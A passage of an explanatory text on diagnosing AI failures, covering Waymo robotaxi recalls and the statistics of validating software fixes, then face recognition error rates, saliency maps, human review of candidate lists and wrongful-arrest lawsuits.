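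The formula also overstates the evidence from a fleet of robotaxis, because their encounters are not independent. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same conditions. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Clean encounters are not independent either. A car that stops correctly for the same bus at the same quiet corner every morning provides much less information than one that meets a different bus each day.

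Software updates also make it harder to know whether a fix has worked. Waymo's driving system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and the release that made it pass school buses came a month later. Koopman observes that if the failures were new that autumn, the earlier miles were driven by different software and did not predict how the new version would behave. Strictly, the count of clean encounters should restart after every release that might affect the behaviour, so a company that updates its cars every few weeks may never reach 30,000 clean encounters on one version.

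Even a correct count covers only the failures that someone notices. If people detect a fraction c of violations and detect none in n encounters, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/(cn). Suppose Waymo's cars have met 20,000 stopped school buses since March and one violation in four leads to a citation. The absence of citations then shows that the violation rate is below about 1 in 1,700, rather than the 1 in 6,700 it would show if every violation led to a citation. These numbers are invented, since Waymo's statement includes neither the number of encounters nor the detection rate. Detection also varies between cities. Koopman notes that Austin's school buses have enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to see a violation. Schools were also closed for the summer during part of the time since March.

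Waymo may be able to do better than this because its cars record what happens around them. The company could search those records for every encounter with a stopped bus and check what the car did. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped bus. With that number, the agency can compare failure rates before and after the update, which outsiders can't do from the published counts.

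### Replay and simulation

Waymo could hardly have waited for 30,000 encounters while its cars were passing school buses. It began installing the update six days after the committee's decision. The company reports that validation succeeded but does not describe it. Engineers typically use recordings and simulators for a quick test of this kind.

In a replay, engineers feed the recorded sensor data from a failure into the new software and check what it decides. Replays are inexpensive and repeatable, and they use real scenes. But the recording doesn't change in response to the new software's decisions. Suppose the original car waited eight seconds at a stopped school bus and then drove past it, while the new software decides to stay. From the ninth second on, the recorded images come from a moving car, so they no longer match what the cameras on a stationary car would record. A replay can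 therefore confirm that the new software doesn't repeat the original decision, but it may not show whether the car would wait until the stop arm goes in.

A simulation can continue the scene. A program computes what the sensors would pick up from the car's new position and moves the bus, the children and the other cars accordingly. Engineers can also vary the scene, for example by adding rain or a second bus, and run thousands of versions overnight. But the simulated bus driver and children behave as their programmers expect. If real bus drivers edge forward before they retract the stop arm, and simulated ones never do, a car that misreads this movement will pass every test. The incident in January could be reproduced only in a simulation that included the remote assistant and allowed the assistant to give a wrong answer.

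In simulation, the 3/n rule limits the failure rate only for the mix of scenes that the engineers chose. Thirty thousand simulations without a failure show that this rate is below 1 in 10,000, but the rate on the road may be higher if the mix does not represent real streets well. The saved failures are even less like a random sample, especially if the engineers adjusted the software until it passed them. Keeping some saved failures back until the final test is a simple precaution against such tuning, although with about twenty known incidents there are few to spare.

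### When a new version breaks what used to work

Engineers call it a regression when a change breaks something that worked before. By Waymo's account, the August release was one. Average scores can easily hide regressions, as in this invented comparison of two versions of a driving system on 10,000 saved scenes:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,870 | 30 |
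| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

The new version handles 9,920 scenes correctly and the old one 9,900, so the average has improved. But the new version fails in 30 scenes that the old one handled. If those are scattered over many situations, the new version may still be worth releasing. If most of them involve school buses, the release has introduced a dangerous fault, and an engineer will see it only if she looks at the 30 scenes.

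Regressions can occur even when nobody has changed the data or the code. On average, two of D'Amour and colleagues' equally accurate copies of an image classifier disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary test pictures. Replacing one copy with another could therefore have turned up to 8% of all answers from right to wrong, or about one in ten of the first copy's right answers. The actual share must be somewhat lower, because two copies can also disagree when both are wrong. The networks in a robotaxi probably make fewer errors than this classifier, so fewer such reversals are possible, but each could matter more.

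To guard against regressions, a company can keep every scene that once caused a failure and release a new version only if it passes all of them. It can also run a new version on its cars without letting it control them, and examine the moments when it would have acted differently from the old one. A third option is to replace the learned model's decision with a fixed rule. If a rule keeps the car stationary while a stop arm is out, retraining the prediction model cannot override it, though the car must still recognise the stop arm. Waymo does not disclose whether its new priorities take the form of such a rule.

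### Restricting the cars instead of repairing them

A company can also prevent a failure by keeping its cars out of situations where it occurs. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, the company used weather-related controls and map changes that same day to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This was an interim remedy, and Waymo was still developing the final one when it filed the report in May.

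Waymo could introduce this restriction within hours because it did not need a diagnosis. The car had detected the water, so the fault may lie in how the software chooses between slowing and stopping, but a car that stays off the road doesn't have to make that choice. The restriction is also easier to check, since Waymo can compare the cars' routes with its maps and weather records. However, it depends on someone predicting where floods will occur. A burst water main on a dry day could still put a car in front of deep water, and the car might again slow down and drive in. NHTSA did not accept the restriction as a full remedy. It marked its reply to Waymo "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report.

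Waymo has tried both approaches more than once with freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of planned closures and responded to them. After the incident with the seven cars in the Bay Area on 18 May, it restricted freeway driving again until it could find the root causes. Its recall report attributes the failure to software that did not recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

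The first version of the report, from 17 June, describes the remedy only in general terms. In the version NHTSA received on 2 July, Waymo lists separate changes for the two faults and a third that slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. The third change limits the danger if the other two fail, which is sensible when engineers are unsure they have found every cause. Waymo began resuming freeway service on 25 June and had updated all its driverless vehicles by 29 June.

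Waymo's cars again entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November, according to recall documents summarised in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the last three entries came three days after Waymo changed its operating limits to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures. This partial restriction had therefore also failed. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo halted freeway service nationwide. The company filed a new recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles, and is still working on the remedy.

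No account of these 11 incidents establishes their cause. The June repair may have been incomplete, a later release may have undone part of it, or the cars may have encountered a kind of closure that the engineers had not considered. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

On the same day, Waymo filed a second recall, for cars that do not respond properly to people directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had completed a software update to address this on 6 November. As with the school buses, the cars had the update before Waymo filed the recall, so evidence of whether it works will have to come mostly from later driving.

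For the school buses, the equivalent of leaving the freeways would have been to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off times, as the Austin district had asked. That would probably have prevented the incident at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. But cars that stay off the road don't meet school buses, so the company can't learn whether its repair works in traffic. Koopman mentions an alternative, which is to put safety drivers in the cars. They could stop a car that was about to pass a bus, and the company could count each intervention as a failure without putting a child at risk.

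## Why did face recognition pick this person?

Suppose police search custody photographs for an unknown thief, and the system returns a photograph of a man who was in another town on the day of the theft. The opaque network performs only part of the search, and an investigator can check the other steps for errors.

### The steps of a search

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms from developers around the world. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk by one of its scientists, describes the usual steps:

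1. A detector finds the face in the new image, called the probe. The program then aligns the face, for example by rotating and scaling the image until the eyes are in a standard position.
2. A neural network turns the aligned face into its list of numbers, called a template. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for different people.
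3. The program compares the probe's template with those in the gallery and computes a similarity score for each.
4. It returns either every entry whose score reaches the threshold or a fixed number of top-scoring entries, called a candidate list.
5. A person compares the photographs and decides what to do.

A common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two templates, a and b:

similarity = a·b / (|a| |b|)

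Real templates contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the probe's template is (3, 4) and the gallery holds Adams (4, 3), Brown (0, 5) and Clark (5, 0). Their scores are 24/25 = 0.96, 20/25 = 0.80 and 15/25 = 0.60. With a threshold of 0.9, the system reports only Adams. With a candidate list of two, it returns Adams and Brown.

If the police had never photographed Adams, the system with the threshold would return nothing, while the candidate list would start with Brown. When the person in the probe is not in the gallery, every candidate on the list is wrong, and Brown can come first just because nobody else in the gallery looks more like the thief. Police searches have traditionally used such lists, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025).

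The arithmetic in steps 3 and 4 is easy to check, but the score may depend on more than the two photographs. NIST notes that some developers adjust each score based on the other scores in the search. With such a system, adding a stranger to the gallery can change the score between the probe and Brown. To reproduce a match, an investigator may therefore need the gallery as it was on the day of the search.

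### Why a similarity score is not a probability

Each developer chooses its own scale for scores, so a score of 0.96 does not mean a 96% chance that the photographs show the same person. Some scales run from 0 to 1, some from 0 to 100 and others from 300 to 10,000. The meaning of a score can also change with a new version of the software.

Testers give a score meaning by comparing many pairs of images of different people. The false match rate (FMR) is the fraction of these pairs that score at or above a given threshold. Grother used four algorithms to compare two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. The table gives the FMR for a threshold equal to each score.

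| Algorithm | Score | False match rate at that score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 2024 | 6803.72 | Below 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | Below 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | 1 in 500 | Failed match |
| Cogent, 2014 | 2521 | About 1 in 2 | Failed match |

Paravision's 0.41 is much stronger evidence than NEC's 0.56, since different people reach it far less often.

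The false match rate is the chance that images of two different people will score above the threshold. An officer who has a match needs to know a different probability, the chance that the match is wrong. That depends on the false match rate, but also on how many comparisons the system made and how often the person in the probe image is in the gallery.

### From one comparison to a whole gallery

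Assume that the comparisons in a search are independent and all have the same false match rate. If the person in the probe is not in a gallery of N people, a search avoids a false match only if all N comparisons stay below the threshold. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

If comparisons are independent, the chance that a search returns at least one false match is 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ, where FMR is the false match rate of a single comparison and N is the number of faces in the gallery that belong to other people. With a false match rate of one in a million and a million such faces, the chance is 1 − (0.999999)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. When N × FMR is much smaller than 1, the chance is approximately N × FMR.

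A shop's watchlist is much smaller, but the shop makes many more searches. Suppose 10,000 people visit a day, the watchlist holds 500 faces, and the false match rate is again one in a million. NIST uses the same numbers for a casino looking for known cheats. Each innocent visitor has a 500 × 10⁻⁶ = 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a false alert, so the shop should expect 10,000 / 2,000 = 5 false alerts a day.

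Now suppose two people on the watchlist also come in each day, and the system catches 90% of the watchlisted people who come in. That gives an average of 1.8 correct alerts a day, so about 74% of all alerts (5 / 6.8) are false. The table shows how this share changes under other invented assumptions.

| Assumption | False alerts a day | Correct alerts a day | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
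| Original example | 5 | 1.8 | 74% |
| Stricter threshold: FMR of 1 in 10 million, 80% caught | 0.5 | 1.6 | 24% |
| Watchlist of 5,000, still two listed visitors | 50 | 1.8 | 97% |
| Twenty listed visitors instead of two | 5 | 18 | 22% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the same false match rate for three of these four rows. A guard who knows only that rate cannot tell whether an alert is probably right.

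The comparisons in a search aren't fully independent, because they all use the same probe. A blurred probe, for example, might match twenty entries. The average number of false matches would be the same, but they would be concentrated in fewer searches, so the chance of a search producing at least one would be below 63%. Some algorithms also search an index instead of comparing the probe with every entry, and for some of these the false alarm rate hardly rises as the gallery grows. NIST therefore advises testing searches directly instead of relying on the formula.

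### What the latest tests show

NIST measures two error rates for searches. The false alarm rate is how often a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns a match. The miss rate is how often a search for someone who is in the gallery fails to return that person. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate and increases the miss rate.

The main rankings set a separate threshold for each algorithm and test to give a false alarm rate of 0.3%. In August 2026, NIST published results for a new algorithm from the French company Idemia. The table shows how much the algorithm's miss rates vary across different kinds of images, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale in latest*.

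| Images compared | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Police mugshots with mugshots (gallery of 1.6 million) | 0.05% |
| Visa photographs with border photographs | 0.13% |
| Webcam pictures with mugshots | 0.55% |
| Border photographs with border photographs | 1.21% |
| Visa photographs with kiosk pictures | 4.74% |
| Side views with mugshots | 7.50% |

The September results cover more developers, and Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* compares galleries of different sizes. The median miss rate was 0.61% for 640,000 people, 1.24% for three million, 2.58% for six million and 10.34% for 12 million. This is probably partly because larger galleries contain more lookalikes. Keeping the false alarm rate at 0.3% then requires a higher threshold, and more of the correct matches fall below it.

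These are excellent results for the best algorithms, but we can learn little from a low miss rate about the risk to an innocent person, because NIST holds the false alarm rate constant. With a false alarm rate of 0.3%, a system that searched for 10,000 unlisted visitors a day would produce 30 false alerts a day.

Buyers also don't always get an algorithm as accurate as the best ones. NIST now admits newcomers to its search test only if they miss at most 2.5% of true matches in its one-to-one comparison test, at a false match rate of one in a million. About three in ten of the algorithms with published results would fail this requirement, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition*. After a further update in early October, NIST closed the search test for a month to add images that come from more kinds of cameras, vary more in quality,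 and were taken further apart in time. Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition identification tests reopen with new entry rules* gives 30 November 2026 as the reopening date.

### Differences between groups of people

A single false match rate also doesn't show the large differences between demographic groups. NIST describes an algorithm that, at one fixed threshold, falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

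Searches also return the wrong person more often for some groups than for others. In tests with a gallery of about 350,000 people, NIST used region of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity. With one algorithm, a search for an East Asian woman who was not in the gallery returned another East Asian woman about 1 time in 16. For Eastern European men, the rate was about 1 in 1,300.

Part of such a gap can come from the makeup of the gallery. In one NIST example, the false alarm rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women. But the gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had 3.4 times as many chances of being falsely matched with someone in her own group. Dividing 200 by 3.4 leaves a factor of roughly 60 that group size does not explain.

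A hypothetical example from NIST shows how the two effects combine. A gallery contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The algorithm never confuses a woman with a man, and its false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men. The false alarm rate is then about 20,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 20% for women and 80,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.8% for men. If the operator searches the gallery for 1,000 unlisted women and 1,000 unlisted men, about 200 women and 8 men will cause false alarms, so women will account for 96% of the false alarms even though they make up a fifth of the gallery.

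The difference in false match rates between demographic groups depends heavily on the algorithm. After an adjustment for group size, the rate for West African women was about 60 times that for European women with one algorithm and about four times with another. Some developers have reduced these differences since NIST drew attention to them in 2019, but Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that they persisted in the September tests of one-to-one comparison.

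NIST attributes the differences to training data that lack diversity and to training that does not aim for equal false match rates. This is plausible, but NIST tests the algorithms as black boxes, so it can't trace the differences to particular training data. Critics say its test images are too good to represent real use. NIST replies that high false match rates occur even with good photographs, so poor images cannot be the whole explanation.

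An operator can reduce the harm without diagnosing its cause by making the threshold strict enough for the group with the highest false alarm rate. A system normally uses one threshold for everyone because it cannot adjust the threshold to the person in the probe, so the stricter setting increases the miss rate for all groups, including those whose false alarm rate was already low.

### Where false matches come from

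Poor image quality is a likely cause of false matches. Face recognition works reliably only within certain limits of pose, lighting, sharpness and resolution, which Grother calls the "capture envelope". Outside these limits, the similarity scores between different people can rise. He shows that two different people received a high score when one of the images measured only 32 by 24 pixels, and that the false match rate increased as heads turned to the side. Such images may lack the details that distinguish two faces, but he does not establish the cause.

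More often, a poor image lowers the score of the right person. Someone else may then rank first on a candidate list, which can also lead to a wrong match. An old gallery photograph has the same effect. In Grother's test of people photographed as young teenagers and searched for ten years later, one 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. NIST's 2019 report on face searches found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with such a weak score that a human had to decide (NIST (2019)).

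Lookalikes cause false matches even with perfect photographs. A larger gallery is more likely to contain a stranger who resembles the person in the probe, or that person's identical twin. In Grother's tests with 12 million mugshots, some apparent false matches were correct matches to a person mistakenly enrolled under two identities. Such record errors may still lead the police to look for the wrong name.

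The threshold can also be wrong for the place where the system runs. Buyers often use the developer's recommended threshold, which may come from trials with different groups of people. If the shop's visitors belong mainly to a group with a higher false match rate, the system will produce more false alerts than the developer predicted.

Operators can also lower the threshold themselves. Grother gives an example using a system by Clearview AI, a company that sells face search to police forces. A search with a threshold of 45 returns nothing, so the operator repeats it with a threshold of 42. The system now returns two people, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. Both become leads in an investigation, although the photographs are no more alike than before.

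An investigator can narrow down the cause of a false match by repeating the search with one thing changed. If a sharper frame from the same video removes the match, the original probe image probably caused it. If a second algorithm also gives the wrong man a high score, he may look like the thief. If it gives him a low score, the match may depend on chance details of the first network's training, as did the differences D'Amour and colleagues found between equally accurate copies of a network.

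### Which parts of the face drove the score?

If the network is the suspected cause, an engineer may want to know which parts of the two faces produced the high score. The simplest method is to cover part of a face and compare the images again. Suppose two photographs score 0.82 and the threshold for a match is 0.75. Covering the mouth lowers the score to 0.80, which is still a match, but covering the eyes lowers it to 0.61, which is not.

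In *Canonical Saliency Maps*, John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021) developed this into a method for comparing many faces. Ordinary heat maps tend to highlight the middle of the picture, which is uninformative because that's where the face is. Their program moves a small square over the face and records how much the network's confidence drops at each position. It then fits a three-dimensional model of a head to the photograph and uses it to transfer each drop to the corresponding point on a standard face seen from the front. Because all the maps have the same layout, the program can average them to show what a network generally relies on. The average hardly changes after 1,000 images.

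The most important area for a recognition network was the triangle formed by the eyes and nose. The maps were similar when the network had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. To make these maps, the researchers covered the same region in both photographs and measured the similarity relative to the threshold.

The averages also showed, unexpectedly, that a network that classified faces as male or female relied mostly on the corners of the eyes. The researchers suspected that it was responding to eye make-up, because the training pictures showed celebrities. When they tested pictures of people with and without make-up, every man received a lower "male" score with make-up, and some of the network's answers changed. Unlike the heat maps in Adebayo and colleagues' tests with hospital tags, this one suggested a fault that the researchers didn't already know about. But John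 and colleagues tested only a few pictures, and classifying gender is a different task from recognising a person.

The researchers tested the maps in three other ways. When they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, the maps changed, as they should. Darkening the highlighted areas reduced the network's confidence more than darkening the areas chosen by GradCAM and two related methods. In a survey, 154 people made more mistakes about a face's gender or expression when the darkening followed the new maps. The second test favours the new method, because that method also finds important areas by covering them. The survey shows that the areas matter to people, which is not evidence that the network uses them.

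More recent methods try to describe a match in familiar terms or to work without a separate explanation tool. *Found in Translation* (2025) scores named regions of the face, such as the eyes, and tests the ranking by covering regions from the most to the least important. The researchers also pasted one person's eyes, or half of the face, onto another person's photograph to see whether the method's similarity map marked the copied part. The map responded to these changes, but the researchers warn that altering one patch can change how the network processes the whole face.

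*Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) compares faces through small patches, some only 28 pixels wide, and uses two measures to evaluate the resulting maps of which regions matter most. Deletion covers the regions in order of importance, starting with the most important, and records how quickly the similarity score falls. Insertion reveals them in the same order and records how quickly the score rises. For example, suppose that covering successive quarters of a face lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 with one map, and to 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0 with another. The areas under the two deletion curves are about 0.28 and 0.48. The first map is better because covering the regions it ranks highest lowers the score faster.

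xFace, the patch method's closest competitor on these measures, runs the network 2,260 times to make a single map. *FAME* (2026), a newer method for face recognition and other image classifiers, builds its maps from the activations of the network's internal features.

These maps show where the similarity came from, but not why the network gives two strangers' noses a high similarity score. In the patch method's tests, the important areas were typically the nose and eyes, and masking them sharply lowered the similarity scores for pairs of different people. An engineer can't learn much about one false match from a map that marks the same areas for most pairs. A map is more useful when it marks something unusual, such as a pair of glasses, which the engineer can cover or edit out to see whether the match disappears.

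### How well do people check the candidates?

When a search returns a candidate list with no threshold, only the human reviewer protects an innocent person who resembles a suspect missing from the gallery. The algorithm produces a false alarm in every search for such a suspect, so the false alarm rate of the whole procedure is the rate at which reviewers wrongly choose someone from the list. If that rate were one in ten, a tenth of searches for people outside the gallery would point to an innocent person.

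Grother cites an experiment on this task by White, Dunn, Schmid and Kemp, *Error rates in users of automatic face recognition software* (2015). Participants looked at lists of eight candidate faces from a system that checks passport applications for fraud, and decided whether the applicant was in each list. They made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate. Experience alone did not seem to help, and the examiners may have had more natural ability as well as more training.

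The task is hard because the algorithm has already removed the easy cases. It selects the few strangers in a huge gallery who look most like the person in the probe. People who are good at telling two randomly chosen strangers apart may still fail with these. The reviewer also tends to be tired, hurried, untrained or unfamiliar with the group the faces belong to, and Grother lists all of these as conditions in which algorithms do much better than people.

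Choosing reviewers for their ability may help. Phillips and colleagues (2018) asked several groups to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. In Grother's summary, professional examiners, less specialised reviewers and "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional memory for faces, did about equally well as groups. But accuracy varied widely within each group, and four of the groups included people who ranked the pairs without error, so a job title is a poor guarantee of accuracy. However, the participants judged isolated pairs, not lists of lookalikes that an algorithm had selected.

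People still have some advantages. They are good at recognising someone they know well, and with clear images they can sometimes tell twins apart. They can also rule out a match because of a small feature, such as a mole that appears in only one photograph. Most importantly, a reviewer can use information the algorithm does not have, such as the suspect's height or a record of where he was.

Suppose a guard in the shop with five false and 1.8 correct alerts a day rejects 80% of the false alerts and accepts 80% of the correct ones. He will stop one innocent shopper and 1.44 listed people on an average day, so about 41% of the people he stops will be innocent. This assumes he is equally likely to reject each false alert, but the ones he accepts will probably involve the shoppers who look most like someone on the watchlist. A second guard who checks the same two photographs may well make the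 same mistake.

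## What is owed to a person whom face recognition misidentified?

Few laws require anyone to tell a misidentified person why an algorithm matched her face. Most existing duties concern how people use the match. Police may need other evidence before they arrest someone, and a shop may have to tell customers that it scans their faces. An officer owes some duties to a judge rather than to the suspect, so they protect people who never hear of them.

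### An arrest needs more than a match

In the United States, the main protection is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which requires police to have probable cause for an arrest. Probable cause means facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed the crime. On 6 November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky held in Osorio v. Kilmer that a face recognition match alone does not provide probable cause.

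Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* sets out the plaintiff's allegations. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a cheque with a fake driving licence at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through a face recognition system. The system returned a police booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name, which Kilmer decided was Osorio's. Osorio and the man in the video were both Black and had facial hair, but their heads, haircuts, features and complexions differed. In his sworn complaint, Kilmer wrote only that he had found the photograph with investigative tools and that the two men matched. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025. He spent 15 days in custody, and a grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May, after he proved that he had been at work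 in Nebraska, where he lived.

A warrant normally protects an officer from a claim of wrongful arrest. The protection fails if the officer obtained the warrant with knowingly or recklessly misleading statements and the rest of the application does not establish probable cause. Judge S. Chad Meredith found that Osorio had alleged both. He saw "good reason" to think no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of his method, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). On this reasoning, the officer owes the judge who issues the warrant an honest account of how he found the suspect. Neither a description of the network nor the similarity score would have fixed the application, since even a high score is still uncorroborated.

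Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. He argued that no earlier case had held that relying on face recognition alone was unconstitutional. Meredith replied that some violations are too obvious to need a precedent. He imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, whether each passer-by is the culprit and requests a warrant for the first one who gets a yes. Face recognition is probably more reliable, as Meredith conceded. A top-ranked candidate is far more likely than a random passer-by to be the culprit, but only if the culprit is in the gallery.

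The ruling came early in the case, when Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and may still be granted immunity based on the evidence. Other courts do not have to follow a single district judge. Techdirt's *Ohio Judge* reports that an Ohio judge had already decided that a Clearview AI match was not probable cause for a search in a murder case. That dispute was before an appeals court in April 2026, when NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, filed its *Ohio v. Tolbert brief* (2026). A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

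### A match as an investigative lead

Police forces and vendors usually answer such cases by saying that a match is only a lead. An officer may use it to decide whom to investigate, but must find other evidence before an arrest. In principle this is a sensible way to use an imperfect tool. A detective with ten candidates can check where each was at the time of the crime, and she loses little if all ten are innocent. But the rule protects people only if detectives make those checks.

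According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in Robert Dillon's lawsuit, an algorithm flagged Dillon, a resident of Fort Myers, Florida, as the man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The complaint says he had never been there. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) summarises the lawsuit's account of the investigation. The first officer photographed the security video on the screen with his phone instead of copying it, so the picture was coarse. The suspect's face was also partly in shadow and turned to the side. The police report gave the software's confidence as 93%. A search of licence plate records did not place Dillon's vehicles in Jacksonville Beach within 48 hours of the incident.

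If the allegations are right, the police also had better leads. The suspect was picking up food that someone had ordered ahead, so McDonald's probably had an account name and payment details. The manager knew him as a regular customer, which made Dillon, who lived 300 miles away, an unlikely match. Officers never asked for the order records or looked for video of earlier visits. They arrested Dillon in August 2024, nine months after the incident, and prosecutors dropped the case when his lawyer showed that he had been at work.

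The 93% similarity score may have made things worse, because an officer who read it as the probability of a correct match would have seen little reason to keep looking for evidence.

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which oversees the system, told ABC News that the officer had been wrong to arrest someone solely because of a search result. The office teaches that the technology is "an investigative tool only", and it said that only the officer was liable (ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026)). Dillon agrees that the arrest was wrong but disagrees about who is liable. Dillon first sued the sheriff too, but dropped the sheriff as a defendant in the amended complaint.

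Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes how guards at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, stopped Jason Killinger in September 2023 after the casino's face recognition system matched him with a man banned for falling asleep there. Killinger carried several identity documents that contradicted the match, including a driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. Officer Richard Jager phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger and settle the matter with fingerprints. Jager suspected that someone at the licensing agency had helped Killinger obtain a false identity, rather than that the match was wrong.

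In January 2026, Jager testified that the arrest should never have happened, that such a match requires corroboration, and that Reno officers customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses. The force had no policy on the subject, and the judge has allowed Killinger to sue the city over its training. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* adds that, according to court records, a superior ordered a detective not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful. Killinger has asked the judge to find the city liable without a trial.

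Angela Lipps of Tennessee alleges that she spent about six months in jail for bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that police in West Fargo had licensed the Clearview system that identified her. A detective in neighbouring Fargo then obtained a warrant without corroborating the result, according to her complaint. Wendela reports in *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing* that the photograph matched to her was connected to a fake identity card the thief had used. If the card carried Lipps's own picture, the network may have recognised her correctly. The mistake would then have been to assume that the woman pictured on the card was the woman who used it, and studying the network would not reveal that mistake.

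| Person | Was there a rule against relying on a match alone? | What showed that the police had the wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| Osorio | Yes, in the Florence police policy | He was at work in Nebraska |
| Dillon | Yes, in the system's training, according to the sheriff | He was at work |
| Lipps | Yes, in West Fargo and state policies, according to her complaint | Bank records placed her in Tennessee |
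| Killinger | No policy at the Reno police | Video of the banned man showed someone else |

A rule existed in three of the four cases, and the plaintiffs say officers ignored it each time. Police have ignored vendors' warnings too. According to the Columbus Free Press, the police who arrested Randal Quran Reid over a Clearview result had signed an agreement that called such results indicative and not definitive. A Washington Post investigation of eight wrongful arrests found that some officers treated the software's suggestions as facts, and one report described a result as a "100% match" (Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025)). Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, count 14 people whom US police have wrongfully arrested after a false match.

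All of these cases came to light because something went wrong. Many detectives may have followed the rule, found nothing and moved on to another suspect, and such cases don't lead to lawsuits. The fourteen arrests are therefore weak evidence of how often police misuse a match. But they show that a policy or a contract term protects nobody unless someone checks, before the arrest, that the other evidence exists.

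The other evidence also has to be independent of the match. Suppose police search a million photographs and find a man who closely resembles a thief. They show a witness his picture along with pictures of five other men, and she picks him. She has confirmed that he looks like the thief, but the algorithm selected him for that resemblance, so her choice adds little evidence that he is the thief.

In June 2024, Detroit reached a settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongfully arrested in 2020 for stealing watches. Under the settlement, police may not arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result, or put a person it identifies in a photo line-up without independent evidence linking him to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers and to audit earlier cases in which it had used the technology to obtain arrest warrants. These rules are stricter than the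 usual statement that a match is only a lead, and a court can enforce them, but they bind only Detroit.

### What a defendant can find out

A suspect cannot contest a match she doesn't know about. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* warns that by the time the defence sees the evidence, the case may rest on a car, stolen property or a confession that police obtained after the match. A phrase such as Kilmer's "investigative tools" can hide the search that first led police to the defendant.

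In State v. Arteaga (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about a face recognition search. Detectives investigating a robbery had received no match from their own state's system and had then sent video to the New York police, whose analyst named Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses later picked him from a set of photographs. His lawyers asked for details of the search and the system, including error rates, the image the analyst had used, any edits to it, and the analyst's qualifications. The trial judge refused the request, but the appeals court reversed that decision because the defence needed the information to test the identification and raise reasonable doubt.

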